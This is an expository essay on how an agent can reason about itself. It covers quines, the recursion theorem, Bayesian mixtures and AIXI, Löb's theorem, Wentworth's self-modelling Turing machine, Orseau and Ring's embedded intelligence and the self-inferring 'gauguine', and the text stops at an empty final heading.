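# Bayesian self-models and quines as designs for an intelligence that reasons about itself

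## How a program can contain itself, and what a Bayesian agent must believe

A self-model is an agent's beliefs about its own code, future actions or beliefs. Most mathematical theories of rational choice have no place for one because they treat the reasoner as outside the world it reasons about. Researchers in agent foundations, which studies what an ideal reasoner would be like in principle, have tried to include the reasoner by using two older ideas. The first, from the theory of computation, is that a program can contain its own source code. The second, from probability theory, is that a Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and updates them as evidence arrives. The mathematics allows some of these hypotheses to be about the reasoner itself. Together, these ideas raise the question of whether a general intelligence could be a Bayesian reasoner that reasons about its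 own program, among other things.

A program can output its own description, and two lines of code are enough to show it. Two objections make this seem impossible, but both are mistaken. Yanofsky notes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that building a machine that outputs its own description would seem to require having the description, and so the machine, in advance. A description stored inside the machine would also seem to need a smaller description inside itself, and so on without end.

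### Quines and the recursion theorem

A quine is a program that produces its own source code without reading it from outside. (Opening its own file on the disk counts as cheating.) Here is one in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r\nprint(c %% c)'
print(c % c)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program under the name `c`, with `%r` marking where the template's own text belongs. In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The second line replaces `%r` with the text of `c` and prints the result. `%r` inserts text as a programmer would type it, including the quotation marks, so the inserted text reproduces the quoted part of the first line. The rest of the template reproduces everything else, so the output matches the program character for character.

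The template is 20 characters long in a program of 40, and it has a hole where a copy of itself would go. The program uses those 20 characters twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as text to copy. Putting the whole program between the quotation marks of `print('...')` would not work, because the quoted program would have to contain itself again. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, match this method to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann worked out from the late 1940s. One component of his machine builds whatever a blueprint describes. Another copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so the blueprint doesn't need to include a description of itself. A controller then attaches the copy to the newly built machine.

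An agent gains little from printing its own code. It needs to compute with it, and that is what the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 adds: any program can be written so that it can obtain and use its own source code. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, gives the exact form. Take any program $p$ with two inputs, the first a program text and the second some data $d$. Then there is a program $p^*$ with one input such that

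$$p^*(d) = p(p^*, d) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

$p^*$ behaves as $p$ would if given the text of $p^*$ as its first input. If $p$ returns its first input, $p^*$ is a quine. If $p$ returns 1 when its two inputs match and 0 otherwise, $p^*$ accepts only its own text. $p^*$ could also count its own instructions or run a copy of itself on a smaller input. Jones uses the latter method to obtain the factorial function in a language without built-in recursion.

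The proof uses the same construction as a quine. Let $s(q, x)$ be a routine that fixes the first input of a two-input program $q$ at $x$ and returns the resulting one-input program. Let $r(q, d)$ be a program that computes $s(q, q)$ and then runs $p$ on the result and $d$. Finally, let $p^* = s(r, r)$. Running $p^*$ on $d$ is the same as running $r$ on $r$ and $d$, which computes $s(r, r) = p^*$ and then runs $p$ on $p^*$ and $d$. Here $r$ is the template, and its first input is the hole, which is filled with $r$ itself.

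Jones describes versions of this self-access in which the program assembles its own text in constant time, whatever the input. Using the text may take much longer. Jones recounts an experiment in which Amtoft and colleagues computed factorials by having a program interpret its own text. For input $n$, the interpreter was interpreting itself $n$ levels deep, and the running time grew exponentially. They then added to the language a constant whose value is the text of the running program, and a direct call to the interpreter already at work. With these additions, the time grew only in proportion to $n$.

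In *Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case illustrates the theorem with a transparent-fronted robot standing before a mirror and a writing board. The robot sees its entire mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, correcting for the reversal of left and right. Because the copy is outside the robot, there is no infinite regress. The builder can design the robot to perform any computation with the copy. Ordinary programs have no mirror, and Case compares how they get their copy to how a single-celled organism replicates.

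### Having the code without having the answer

The robot in Case's picture copies down its mechanism, but not what is going on in the mechanism at that instant. Similarly, a quine outputs its source code, but a running program also has a state, which consists of the contents of its memory and registers and its place in the code. For a neural network, the state is most of what matters. The source code specifies how an abstract neuron behaves and how learning changes it, but the numbers that determine what this particular network does come from training and are stored in memory.

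A memory of $n$ bits cannot hold a separate $n$-bit image of its current contents and have room left for anything else. The agent can, however, save a snapshot to outside storage and study that slightly earlier version of itself. If it is deterministic and has kept a record of its inputs, it can also recompute a past state from its code. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing embedded agents (agents that are part of the world they reason about), that an agent cannot fit inside its own head, since a self-model that followed it in every detail would have to be as big as the agent. This limit applies to a full model of the running agent. The quine is compatible with it because a program's text can be much smaller than the process it starts.

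It is harder for a program to know what its code will output than to have the code. The natural way to find out is for the program to simulate itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a program, which they credit to a textbook by Nigel Cutland, that simulates its own source code for at most $T$ steps. They require the limit because the version of the recursion theorem they use covers only transformations that always finish. Kleene's version lacks this restriction, so a self-simulator without a limit also exists, but it is useless because it must simulate its own simulation and never returns an answer. Even with the limit, a program cannot use this method to predict its output before producing it, since simulating a step takes at least as long as executing it.

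The recursion theorem also limits methods cleverer than simulation. Suppose a forecasting program could take any program text and any input and always answer correctly whether that program would output 1. We could then write a program that obtains its own text, runs the forecaster on that text and its input, and outputs 0 if the forecast is that it will output 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. The forecast would be wrong, so no such forecaster exists. Yanofsky uses the same argument to derive Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide, for all programs, any property of their behaviour that some have and others lack. A particular agent may still be able to prove a good deal about its own code, but having the complete code does not give it a general method for determining what the code will do.

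An agent in this position has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it has not yet computed. A chess player who knows every rule still does not know whether White can force a win. Similarly, an agent that has its full source code but has not finished deliberating does not know its next move. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it assumes that an ideal Bayesian already knows every consequence of its beliefs. This is hard to fix. They note that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich logical theory, and that if a reasoner starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs may swing wildly instead of settling.

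### Mixtures of hypotheses

Leave that aside for a moment and suppose the agent can compute whatever its hypotheses imply. A Bayesian mixture is a weighted average of hypotheses whose weights change by Bayes' rule as data arrive. If hypothesis $\nu$ has weight $w(\nu)$ and gives the next observation $e$ the probability $\nu(e)$, the mixture $\xi$ predicts $e$ with probability

$$\xi(e) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e),$$

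and once $e$ has occurred each weight becomes

$$w_{\text{new}}(\nu) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A hypothesis that gave the observation more probability than the average gains weight, and one that gave it less loses.

An agent that watches its own moves may be unsure which of two programs produces them. On each move, program A goes left with probability 0.9 and program B with probability 0.5. If the agent gives each program a weight of one half, the mixture predicts "left" with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. After the agent goes left, the weight of A rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 / 0.7$, or about 0.64, and the predicted probability of another left move rises to about 0.76. After ten moves, nine left and one right, the weight of A is about 0.975.

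Now suppose the agent actually runs a third program, which strictly alternates left and right. A gives each pair of moves a probability of 0.09 and B gives it 0.25, so after five pairs B has more than 99 per cent of the weight. The mixture will keep predicting "left" with a probability close to one half forever, although each move determines the next, because the true program is not among the hypotheses and no amount of data can add it.

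The missing condition, called the grain of truth, is that the true hypothesis must have positive prior weight. When it holds, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates this result, which is a classic theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. The theorem allows the world to change, so the true hypothesis may include other agents that are themselves learning. Without the condition, a weaker guarantee still holds. The mixture gives any run of data at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that hypothesis $\nu$ gives it, so its total loss in bits exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $\log_2 (1/w(\nu))$. In the example this bound is one bit, but staying within one bit of the better hypothesis is little use if both predict badly. Demski and Garrabrant add that when the true hypothesis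 is absent, the weights can oscillate forever, and estimates of averages or hidden causes can be arbitrarily far off.

### AIXI, and why it is missing from its own hypotheses

The natural response is to include every computable hypothesis. The Solomonoff prior does this, and gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. If coin flips determine the program that a universal computer runs, a particular 10-bit program comes up with probability $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and a particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million. The prior probability of a string of data is the chance that the computer's output begins with that string.

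Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, turns this predictor into an agent. At each step it takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program $q$ that, run on the universal computer $U$ with these actions as input, would produce exactly these observations and rewards, and it weights each program by its length $\ell(q)$. The bracket is the reward still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and pick the best action at every turn. Each $q$ is a candidate for the whole environment, and the agent appears only as a supplier of actions,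 which is what Demski and Garrabrant mean when they call AIXI "dualistic".

AIXI is not among the $q$, even though the list contains every program, because its degree of incomputability is too high. A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can print an endless, never-falling series of estimates that converge to it from below. The Solomonoff probability of a string is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when it prints the string. The total never falls, but we can't tell how far it still has to rise. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities can be approximated in this way. The universal mixture over them is also lower semicomputable, so the predictor belongs to its own hypothesis class.

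AIXI, the agent built on the predictor, lies outside its own class of hypotheses. To choose an action, it must compare expected rewards, which depend on conditional probabilities. Each of these is a ratio of two totals that a program approximates from below, and as the totals rise, the ratio can rise or fall. A program that approximates AIXI may therefore favour "left" at first and "right" later. A lower semicomputable hypothesis cannot switch in this way, because its estimate of a probability never falls, so once it gives "left" more than half the probability, "left" stays ahead. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that with finitely many actions, any lower semicomputable policy would be computable, which AIXI is known not to be. They also show that AIXI as Hutter first defined it is not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can approximate it with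 guesses that eventually settle, even without a signal of when they have. Two actions may be exactly tied in value, and no such program can be relied on to detect the tie. With an infinite future, the original definition of value also conditions on surviving for ever. An agent that accepts an action within some small margin of the best, and uses a different definition of value, is limit-computable. One can then in principle stop the computation at any time and take the current answer, but this agent is still outside the class of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, trace the mismatch to the fact that AIXI's actions are not samples from its own beliefs.

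So an AIXI agent gives no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI. Without a grain of truth, the convergence theorem no longer applies. Simply adding the missing agent to the list does not help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain for two players, a longer list changes the mixture, which changes the best policy, and the new best policy may again be missing. The class must already contain the optimal agents defined over it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) constructed such a class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, using reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

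### Löb's theorem

An agent that has its own source code might try to do without probabilities, prove that its reasoning is sound, and act on the result. The obstacle is a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a theory proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some sentence S, it already proves S. A theory that proved this for every sentence would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't prove that everything it proves is true, which makes it hard for the agent to trust a successor built on the same proof system.

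A design for an agent that reasons about itself therefore has to answer five questions:

1. Where does the self-description come from: does a programmer supply it, does the agent construct it as a quine does, or must the agent infer it from experience?
2. What does it describe: the code, the running state, the future actions or the beliefs?
3. Which paradox or impossibility result does the agent meet when it uses the description?
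4. How does the design avoid it, and what does it give up in exchange?
5. Can the design run on a real computer, or only in the limit, or only with an oracle?

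## A Turing machine that stores a probability model of itself

The simplest way to give an agent a self-description is for the programmer to write it in. Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head seems to rule this out. They argue that an agent smaller than its world can't store even one correct hypothesis about that world in full detail, let alone the many that a Bayesian mixture needs.

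John Wentworth, in *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, replies that writing down a model of a world that contains the model isn't difficult. He relies on lazy evaluation, a programming technique in which the computer stores a rule for generating data and computes each item only when it is needed. The rule "start at 0 and keep adding 2" takes a few bytes to store but describes all the even numbers. Similarly, a short set of equations can describe a world far larger than the equations, and that world can contain the machine that stores them.

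### The equations and the quine

Wentworth's example is a Turing machine, which has a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time by fixed rules. He adds three channels, for input, output and random bits, which each carry $k$ bits per time step. The usual Turing machine has all its input on the tape at the start and can run for any number of steps before giving an answer. Wentworth's version receives data and produces output at every step, whether or not it has finished its calculation. He considers this closer to how a processor or a brain works, because both have only a finite number of steps before a decision is due.

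Let $H_t$ be the state of the head at step $t$, including its position $x_t$, and let $T_{t,i}$ be the symbol in cell $i$. Let $I_t$, $R_t$ and $O_t$ be the input, random and output bits. The head's new state depends on its previous state, the symbol it was reading, and the current input and random bits. A cell's new symbol depends on its old symbol and, if the head was there, on the head. The output depends on the head alone. Given the inputs and random bits, the probability of a whole history of the machine is therefore a product of local terms:

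$$P(H,T,O\mid I,R)=\prod_{t\ge 1}\Big[P(H_t\mid H_{t-1},T_{t-1,x_{t-1}},I_t,R_t)\;P(O_t\mid H_t)\prod_i P(T_{t,i}\mid T_{t-1,i},H_{t-1})\Big]$$

The programmer fixes the starting values $H_0$ and $T_0$, leaving all but a finite stretch of the tape blank. Each term is 1 if the machine's rules allow the step and 0 if they don't, so all the uncertainty comes from the random bits and the inputs. The programmer can add equations for the rest of the world to get probabilities for the inputs. Later inputs may depend on earlier outputs, but no variable depends on its own future, so the model has no circular dependencies.

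The product runs over infinitely many steps and cells, but the same few terms repeat, so a finite set of equations specifies all of it. Any question about a particular step involves only a finite part of the product. If 2,000 cells are non-blank at the start, at most 3,000 are non-blank after 1,000 steps. The calculations use ordinary probability theory. Suppose a random bit sends the head into state A or state B at step 5, and only state A leads to an output of 1 at step 6. The probability of that output is one half. If the machine has a record that it output 1, it can use Bayes' rule to infer that the head was in state A.

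The machine can do these calculations itself if its tape holds the equations. But the equations include the initial contents of the tape, which include the equations, so writing everything out in full would take infinitely many copies. Wentworth avoids this with a quine. In one possible layout, the program is 1,000 cells long and includes the equations and the machine's table of rules. The programmer puts one copy in cells 1 to 1,000 and another, which the program reads but never changes, in cells 1,001 to 2,000. The equations describe the initial tape as the contents of the second block, written twice. To find out what cell 300 or cell 1,300 held at the start, the program reads cell 1,300. This describes the whole initial tape using only two copies of the program.

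That answers the size objection for storage. *Embedded World-Models*, a web version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly allows that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. Such an agent has logical uncertainty about its own hypothesis, which makes Bayes' rule hard to apply, because the agent can't tell how strongly the evidence supports that hypothesis until it works out what the hypothesis predicts. Wentworth's machine has this problem with its model of itself. If it needs 100 steps to work out one step of its own history, then after a million steps it has reconstructed only the first 10,000.

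### Asking the machine for its least likely output

A machine that can calculate probabilities for its own outputs looks open to the trick that defeated the forecasting program: find out what it will do, then do the opposite. Wentworth tries this on his model. The output channel carries two bits. The machine outputs 00 until its computation finishes, and then either 10, which stands for the answer zero, or 11, which stands for the answer one. Its program is an ordinary probabilistic reasoner with one question written in, which asks for the least likely value of the machine's own first non-null output:

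$$t^*=\min\{t: O_t\neq 00\},\qquad \text{answer}=\arg\min_{b\in\{10,\,11\}}P(O_{t^*}=b).$$

Suppose the reasoner is correct and uses no random bits, and the computation finishes with the answer 11. The machine then outputs 11. Because no random bits were used, this output was certain, so 11 was the most likely value and the answer was wrong. The answer 10 fails in the same way. A correct reasoner therefore never finishes, and the machine outputs 00 forever.

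The self-model is consistent, since every variable in it has a definite value. $O_1$ is 00, $O_2$ is 00, and so on for every step. The question has no answer because the machine never produces a non-null output, so there is no first one for $t^*$ to refer to. Wentworth points out that an outside observer with unlimited computing power couldn't answer it either.

Questions about a specific variable don't have this defect. Suppose the programmer asks the machine what it will output at step 1,000 and tells it to output something different. The machine can't correctly predict its output before step 1,000, because it would then output something else and make the prediction false. So at step 1,000 it is still computing and outputs 00. It might finish at step 100,000 and correctly conclude that its output at step 1,000 was 00, which nothing it outputs later can change.

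The original question does have a consistent answer if the machine can use its random bits. If it outputs 10 and 11 with probability one half each, neither value is more likely than the other, so whichever one comes up is a least likely value. No other probability works. If 11 had probability 0.6, the least likely value would be 10, the machine would have to output 10 every time, and the probability of 11 would be zero. Wentworth observes that reaching the fair coin would take a reasoning algorithm quite different from the usual ones. An algorithm that works out the machine's behaviour by following its steps will follow them forever. It would have to find the probability that is consistent with its own use. (Reflective oracles turn this kind of randomising into a general method.)

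Wentworth concludes that the main problem with self-embedded models is finding algorithms that enlarge the set of questions a machine can answer without this kind of trouble. An agent doesn't need to answer every question, but it does need some form of Bayesian updating. The updating can be lazy, meaning that the machine stores its data and consults them only when a question makes them relevant. The agent also needs to compare actions, and Wentworth leaves open which questions that involves, since the answer depends on the decision theory. This gap is large because a planning agent might well ask "What will my first output be once I have finished thinking?", which is the defective part of the diagonal query.

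### What a self-model costs in time

Wentworth's machine starts with one hypothesis about itself, which the programmer supplies. A general agent has to learn about its world, so it must weigh many hypotheses. If it also has to infer its own code from experience, its self-model will be one of them. *World-models containing self-models*, a post on a research forum, suggests that this should not be very hard for computable agents. Jessica Taylor, a researcher in the field, disagreed in the comments.

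Suppose, she argues, that an agent runs every hypothesis of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps. There are about $2^l$ hypotheses, so the agent needs about $2^l \times t$ steps. A hypothesis that describes the agent has only $t$ steps to predict that whole computation. With $l = 10$ and $t = 1{,}000$, the 1,024 programs of exactly ten bits take 1,024,000 steps in total, which is 1,024 times as many as each program gets. If the agent gives each program a million steps, the total rises to more than a billion and the ratio stays the same. The ratio grows with the length of the hypotheses. Ten bits are too few to describe an interesting agent, but at 1,000 bits, which is still a short program, the ratio is a number with 302 digits.

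An exact description of the agent can easily be on the agent's own list of programs, because "Run every program of up to $l$ bits for $t$ steps and weigh the results" is a short instruction. But if that program works by simulation, it can't finish within $t$ steps. So the objection is now about time rather than size, and a quine doesn't address it.

The self-model intended in the post is less demanding. The example is a learning system that plans with a model of how each action changes the state of the world. One action gives a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps, ordinary actions earn 2 points each, and the trap earns 5 points and then nothing. The planner's calculation treats every action as available at every later step, so it values the trap at $5 + 9 \times 2 = 23$ points, against 20 for ordinary play.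 The system can fall into the trap a thousand times without correcting this estimate, because its model covers what actions do but not which actions it will take. The proposed remedy is a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. This model learns the system's own behaviour from experience, so the planner then correctly values the trap at 5 points.

Taylor objects that such a model leaves out the agent's reasoning, so if some feature of its source code affects the outcome, the agent won't find out until it runs that code. The author replies that he means a model of the world that contains an approximate or precise model of the agent, and he accepts that using it would require some treatment of logical uncertainty. A reader of *Embedded World-Models* similarly suggested that the agent could keep a low-resolution "Approximate Self", much as people predict a conversation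 by imagining what a reasonable person would say. The reply was again that the agent would need to reason approximately about the results of its own computations.

The two sides are close, since Taylor agrees that the underlying problem is how a small computation can predict features of a large one. An approximate self-model probably works well where the agent's behaviour is routine. For example, a chess program can predict without repeating its search that it will recapture if its queen is taken. The self-model is least accurate in positions where a long search finds a better move than the obvious one, which are also the positions where the search was worth running.

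### An agent that its environment computes

In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition of intelligence that doesn't require the agent to have a self-model. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* treats the agent as a string of bits inside its environment. The environment can read and overwrite the string, and the environment's laws carry out the agent's computation. The agent has no separate processor, no protected memory and no channel for actions and observations. Anything it learns or does is a change in its bits or in the bits around them.

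Let $\pi_t$ be the string at step $t$. The best string is

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

$\rho$ gives the probability that the environment produces $\pi_t$, given the strings so far. The utility function $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ keep the total of the later scores finite. $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best string might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first string, and afterwards the agent can grow as far as the environment allows.

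With $\tilde l = 1$, for example, the candidates are the strings 0 and 1. Suppose that at each step the environment leaves 0 intact with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise erases the string permanently. The utility is 1 while the string survives, and the steps after the first have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... The value of 0 is then $0.45 + 0.45^2 + \cdots$, or about 0.82, and the value of 1 is about 0.33, so the best agent is 0, although it does no reasoning.

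Orseau and Ring's own, less trivial example uses a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule according to their neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and if $\tilde l$ is large enough, that square may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

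Orseau and Ring recognise that when an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, it also calculates something about itself. Their definition "circumvents this issue entirely" because it scores every string by what happens to it and picks the one with the highest score. Whether that string contains a self-model depends on whether one is useful in its environment. They also note that if the environment can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent does as well as all the others in every environment.

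The definition does not show how to build the agent. A best string exists because there are finitely many strings of at most $\tilde l$ bits, but even a Game of Life square of 100 by 100 cells has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible starting patterns, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about $\rho$ for our own universe. The definition also does not explain how an agent should use a limited capacity to learn, which Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) study in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their agent is also a finite automaton simulated by a universal environment, so it is always smaller than its world. They give it the goal of keeping its future behaviour complex but predictable from its past experience, and they show that an agent with this goal does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiments, standard deep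 networks struggled to sustain such behaviour, while deep networks without nonlinear units did better the larger they were.

Demski and Garrabrant's more basic objection is that Orseau and Ring's definition measures an agent's intelligence by what a super-intelligent designer outside reality would choose to put into it. An agent in the world can't step outside it to decide how to think. Orseau and Ring do say that the programmers who write the first string are part of the environment too. But evaluating $V$ means summing over everything the environment might do, and no programmer inside it is big enough to do that, so the size objection applies to the designer.

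In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) argue that an agent inside the world that rewrites itself faces the same problem as Orseau and Ring's programmers, since it must choose the string that will run next. It can't assume, as AIXI does, that its future versions will act well, because they are just another part of the environment. It has to check that they will, and if it tries to do so by proof, it runs into Löb's theorem.

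## A program that infers its own source code

Wentworth's machine has a correct description of itself because a programmer wrote it on the tape. Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, present a program that works out its description from its own behaviour. It repeatedly guesses its own source code, and the only data it receives are its earlier guesses. Nobody tells it whether a guess was right. They call such a program a gauguine, after Paul Gauguin, who painted *Where Do We Come From? What Are We? Where Are We Going?*

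The name "gauguine" also echoes "quine". Chandra and colleagues call the quine a "nativist", because its self-description is built in, and the gauguine an "empiricist". Chandra had the idea when he reread the journals he had kept at 15. His theories about himself were wrong, but they were good evidence of how he thought at the time. A program's wrong guesses can likewise be evidence of how it works, because a different program would have guessed differently.

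### Programs as hypotheses

Chandra and colleagues wrote the gauguine in Church, a language that adds three operations for probability to the older language Scheme. `sample` draws a value from a distribution. `condition` rules out every case in which a given statement is false. `infer` takes code that uses the other two and returns the distribution of its results. Suppose someone rolls two dice that add up to 7 and asks how likely it is that the first die shows 3 or more. A Church program can use `sample` to roll both dice and `condition` to require that they add up to 7. Six of the 36 rolls meet that condition, and in four of those the first die shows at least 3, so `infer` returns a probability of two thirds.

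The unknown can also be a program. In another of their examples, someone sets aside all the cards in a pack that satisfy a secret rule and draws from them with replacement, getting the king, queen, king and jack of clubs. The hypotheses are short programs that test a card. Their prior probabilities come from a grammar, which builds a program piece by piece through random choices. Longer programs need more choices, so they are generally less likely. "Face card" is a simpler rule than "face card and club", but it allows 12 cards instead of three, so each draw has a probability of 1/12 instead of 1/3. The four draws are therefore $4^4 = 256$ times as likely under the narrower rule, which more than makes up for its lower prior. Its final probability is 0.37, against 0.14 for "face card" and 0.10 for "club".

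Researchers had already inferred random programs from their output before the gauguine. *Learning Probabilistic Programs* (2014) describes an experiment that recovered a procedure for tossing a biased coin, given only a sample of tosses and the text of programs for other distributions. The gauguine differs in that it infers its own source code.

### How the gauguine guesses

The gauguine takes a list of past guesses as input, and the list starts out empty. Each time it runs, it goes through three steps:

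1. Draw a candidate program $q$ from a grammar of programs that make guesses of this kind.
2. For each past guess, run $q$ on only the guesses that came before it, and condition on $q$ having made that guess.
3. Return the resulting distribution over candidates.

A separate loop then draws one program from this distribution, adds it to the list as the new guess, and runs the gauguine again.

Let $w(q)$ be the prior probability of $q$ under the grammar, and let $q(h\mid h_1,\dots,h_{i-1})$ be the probability that $q$ guesses $h$ after seeing the earlier guesses. After $n$ guesses, the weight of $q$ is

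$$w_n(q)\;\propto\; w(q)\prod_{i=1}^{n} q(h_i\mid h_1,\dots,h_{i-1}).$$

This is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, with guesses as the data. The gauguine's own code is one of the programs the grammar can produce, so the mixture has a grain of truth.

When the candidate is the gauguine itself, the gauguine has to run a copy of itself, but this recursion ends because each copy receives a shorter list of past guesses. With $n$ past guesses, the longest list that the gauguine passes to a candidate has $n-1$ guesses, a copy of the gauguine passes its own candidates at most $n-2$, and a copy with an empty list returns the prior. Unlike the unlimited self-simulator of the first section, the gauguine reconstructs only its earlier runs, never its current one. This can still take a lot of computation. If it never stored a result, a gauguine with 15 past guesses would need $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ runs, counting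 the copies inside copies. If it stored the result for each list, it would need only 16.

The published grammar also seems to allow a candidate program that draws a guesser at random and runs it on the whole list. This program can draw itself, so an interpreter that followed every possibility would never finish. Chandra and colleagues don't explain how their interpreter handles such a candidate.

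### The order of its theories

In 100 runs of the experiment, the gauguine almost always guessed its own source code within 15 guesses, though it made some systematic mistakes first.

The first guess is usually the "wild guesser", a program that ignores the list and draws a new guess from the grammar each time. It is very simple, so it has a high prior and is the rational guess when there is no data. After about five guesses, rival hypotheses start to gain on it. One is the "memoryless" program, which takes its past guesses into account but treats each as if it had been made with an empty list. This program is more probable than the correct one for about the first seven guesses. Probability shifts to the correct program at around the tenth guess, and from then on the gauguine guesses its own code reliably.

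The fourth hypothesis, the "omniscient" program, always makes the same guess, which happens to be correct. It is complicated enough to have a low prior, and its probability drops to zero once two different guesses have been made, which usually happens by the second guess.

It takes longer to rule out the wild guesser, because no single guess is impossible for it. Here is one update, with invented numbers. Suppose the current weights are 0.45 for the wild guesser, 0.30 for the memoryless program and 0.05 for the correct program, and that the memoryless program had a prior of 0.05. The next guess is "memoryless". A wild guesser would make this guess with probability 0.05, as it would at any time. The gauguine makes it with probability 0.30, because it draws its guesses from its current weights. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the guess gives

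$$0.45\times 0.05=0.0225 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 0.30=0.015.$$

The odds in favour of the wild guesser fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1. The guess was wrong, but it was evidence for the right answer because the gauguine was more likely than a wild guesser to make it.

The memoryless program is even harder to distinguish from the gauguine. With an empty list, both draw from the grammar. With one past guess, they do the same calculation, because the gauguine made its first guess with an empty list. Their predictions first differ at the third guess, and until enough evidence accumulates, the memoryless program has an advantage because it is slightly simpler.

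Its mistake shows up in how the guesses change over time. On an empty list, the wild guesser, the memoryless program and the gauguine all behave identically. A truly memoryless program would score every past guess as though the list had been empty, so it would never find evidence to separate the three, and the wild guesser would keep its original lead. The gauguine's guesses do move away from the wild guesser, which the memoryless hypothesis can't explain.

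### Three reasons to think it couldn't work

Chandra and colleagues raise three doubts about their own idea. The first is that a program learning about itself without outside feedback seems circular. They reply that the interpreter is outside the program, and each time it runs the program it produces a new fact, namely what the program guessed. This seems right to me. Similarly, someone who doesn't know whether a coin is biased can find out by tossing it, without being told the answer.

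The guesses are limited evidence about the source code because they show only how the program behaves. If two candidates make every guess with the same probabilities, the ratio of their weights never changes from the prior. A copy of the gauguine with a useless extra line would therefore never be ruled out, although its greater length would give it less weight. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) also distinguishes a program's behaviour from the many texts that implement it.

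Chandra and colleagues also say that success was not guaranteed, because the guesses might have gone down some degenerate path. If the inference is exact, however, probability theory guarantees that the gauguine will eventually guess itself, and then do so again and again. The gauguine draws its guesses according to the weights of the hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture. When the data come from one of those hypotheses, its weight, with probability one, does not shrink to zero. The theory doesn't predict how long the first correct guess takes, so the experiment's useful result is the figure of 15 guesses.

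The second doubt arises because language models can degenerate into gibberish when developers train them on their own output, an effect called model collapse. Chandra and colleagues answer that the gauguine treats each guess as its own output, whereas a language model in training has no such information about its data. The memoryless program supports part of this answer. It also treats the guesses as its own, but it is wrong about how it made them and would never detect the error.

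Another difference, which may matter more, is that the gauguine's code never changes and only its list grows. In model collapse, each generation is a new model trained on the output of the last, so one model's errors become the next one's data. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had a small pre-trained language model teach a child model from its own samples. The child learned a short text, the "genome", almost exactly, but acquired only part of its parent's knowledge, and the method needed billions of tokens. It isn't obvious that telling the child where the samples came from would have recovered the rest. Whether language models lack self-knowledge is also an empirical question, and *Imprint Reader* (2026) lists several studies that test how well such models predict and report their own behaviour.

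The third doubt is an old remark, which they take from George Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. They reply that the gauguine doesn't need an explicit description of itself in advance. A short grammar covers a very large space of programs, and the gauguine uses evidence to pick one out. This answers the objection for a short program like the gauguine, whose code is about ten lines long. But a brain or a trained neural network is hard to understand mostly because of its state, and the gauguine doesn't try to infer state.

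### What the programmer supplies

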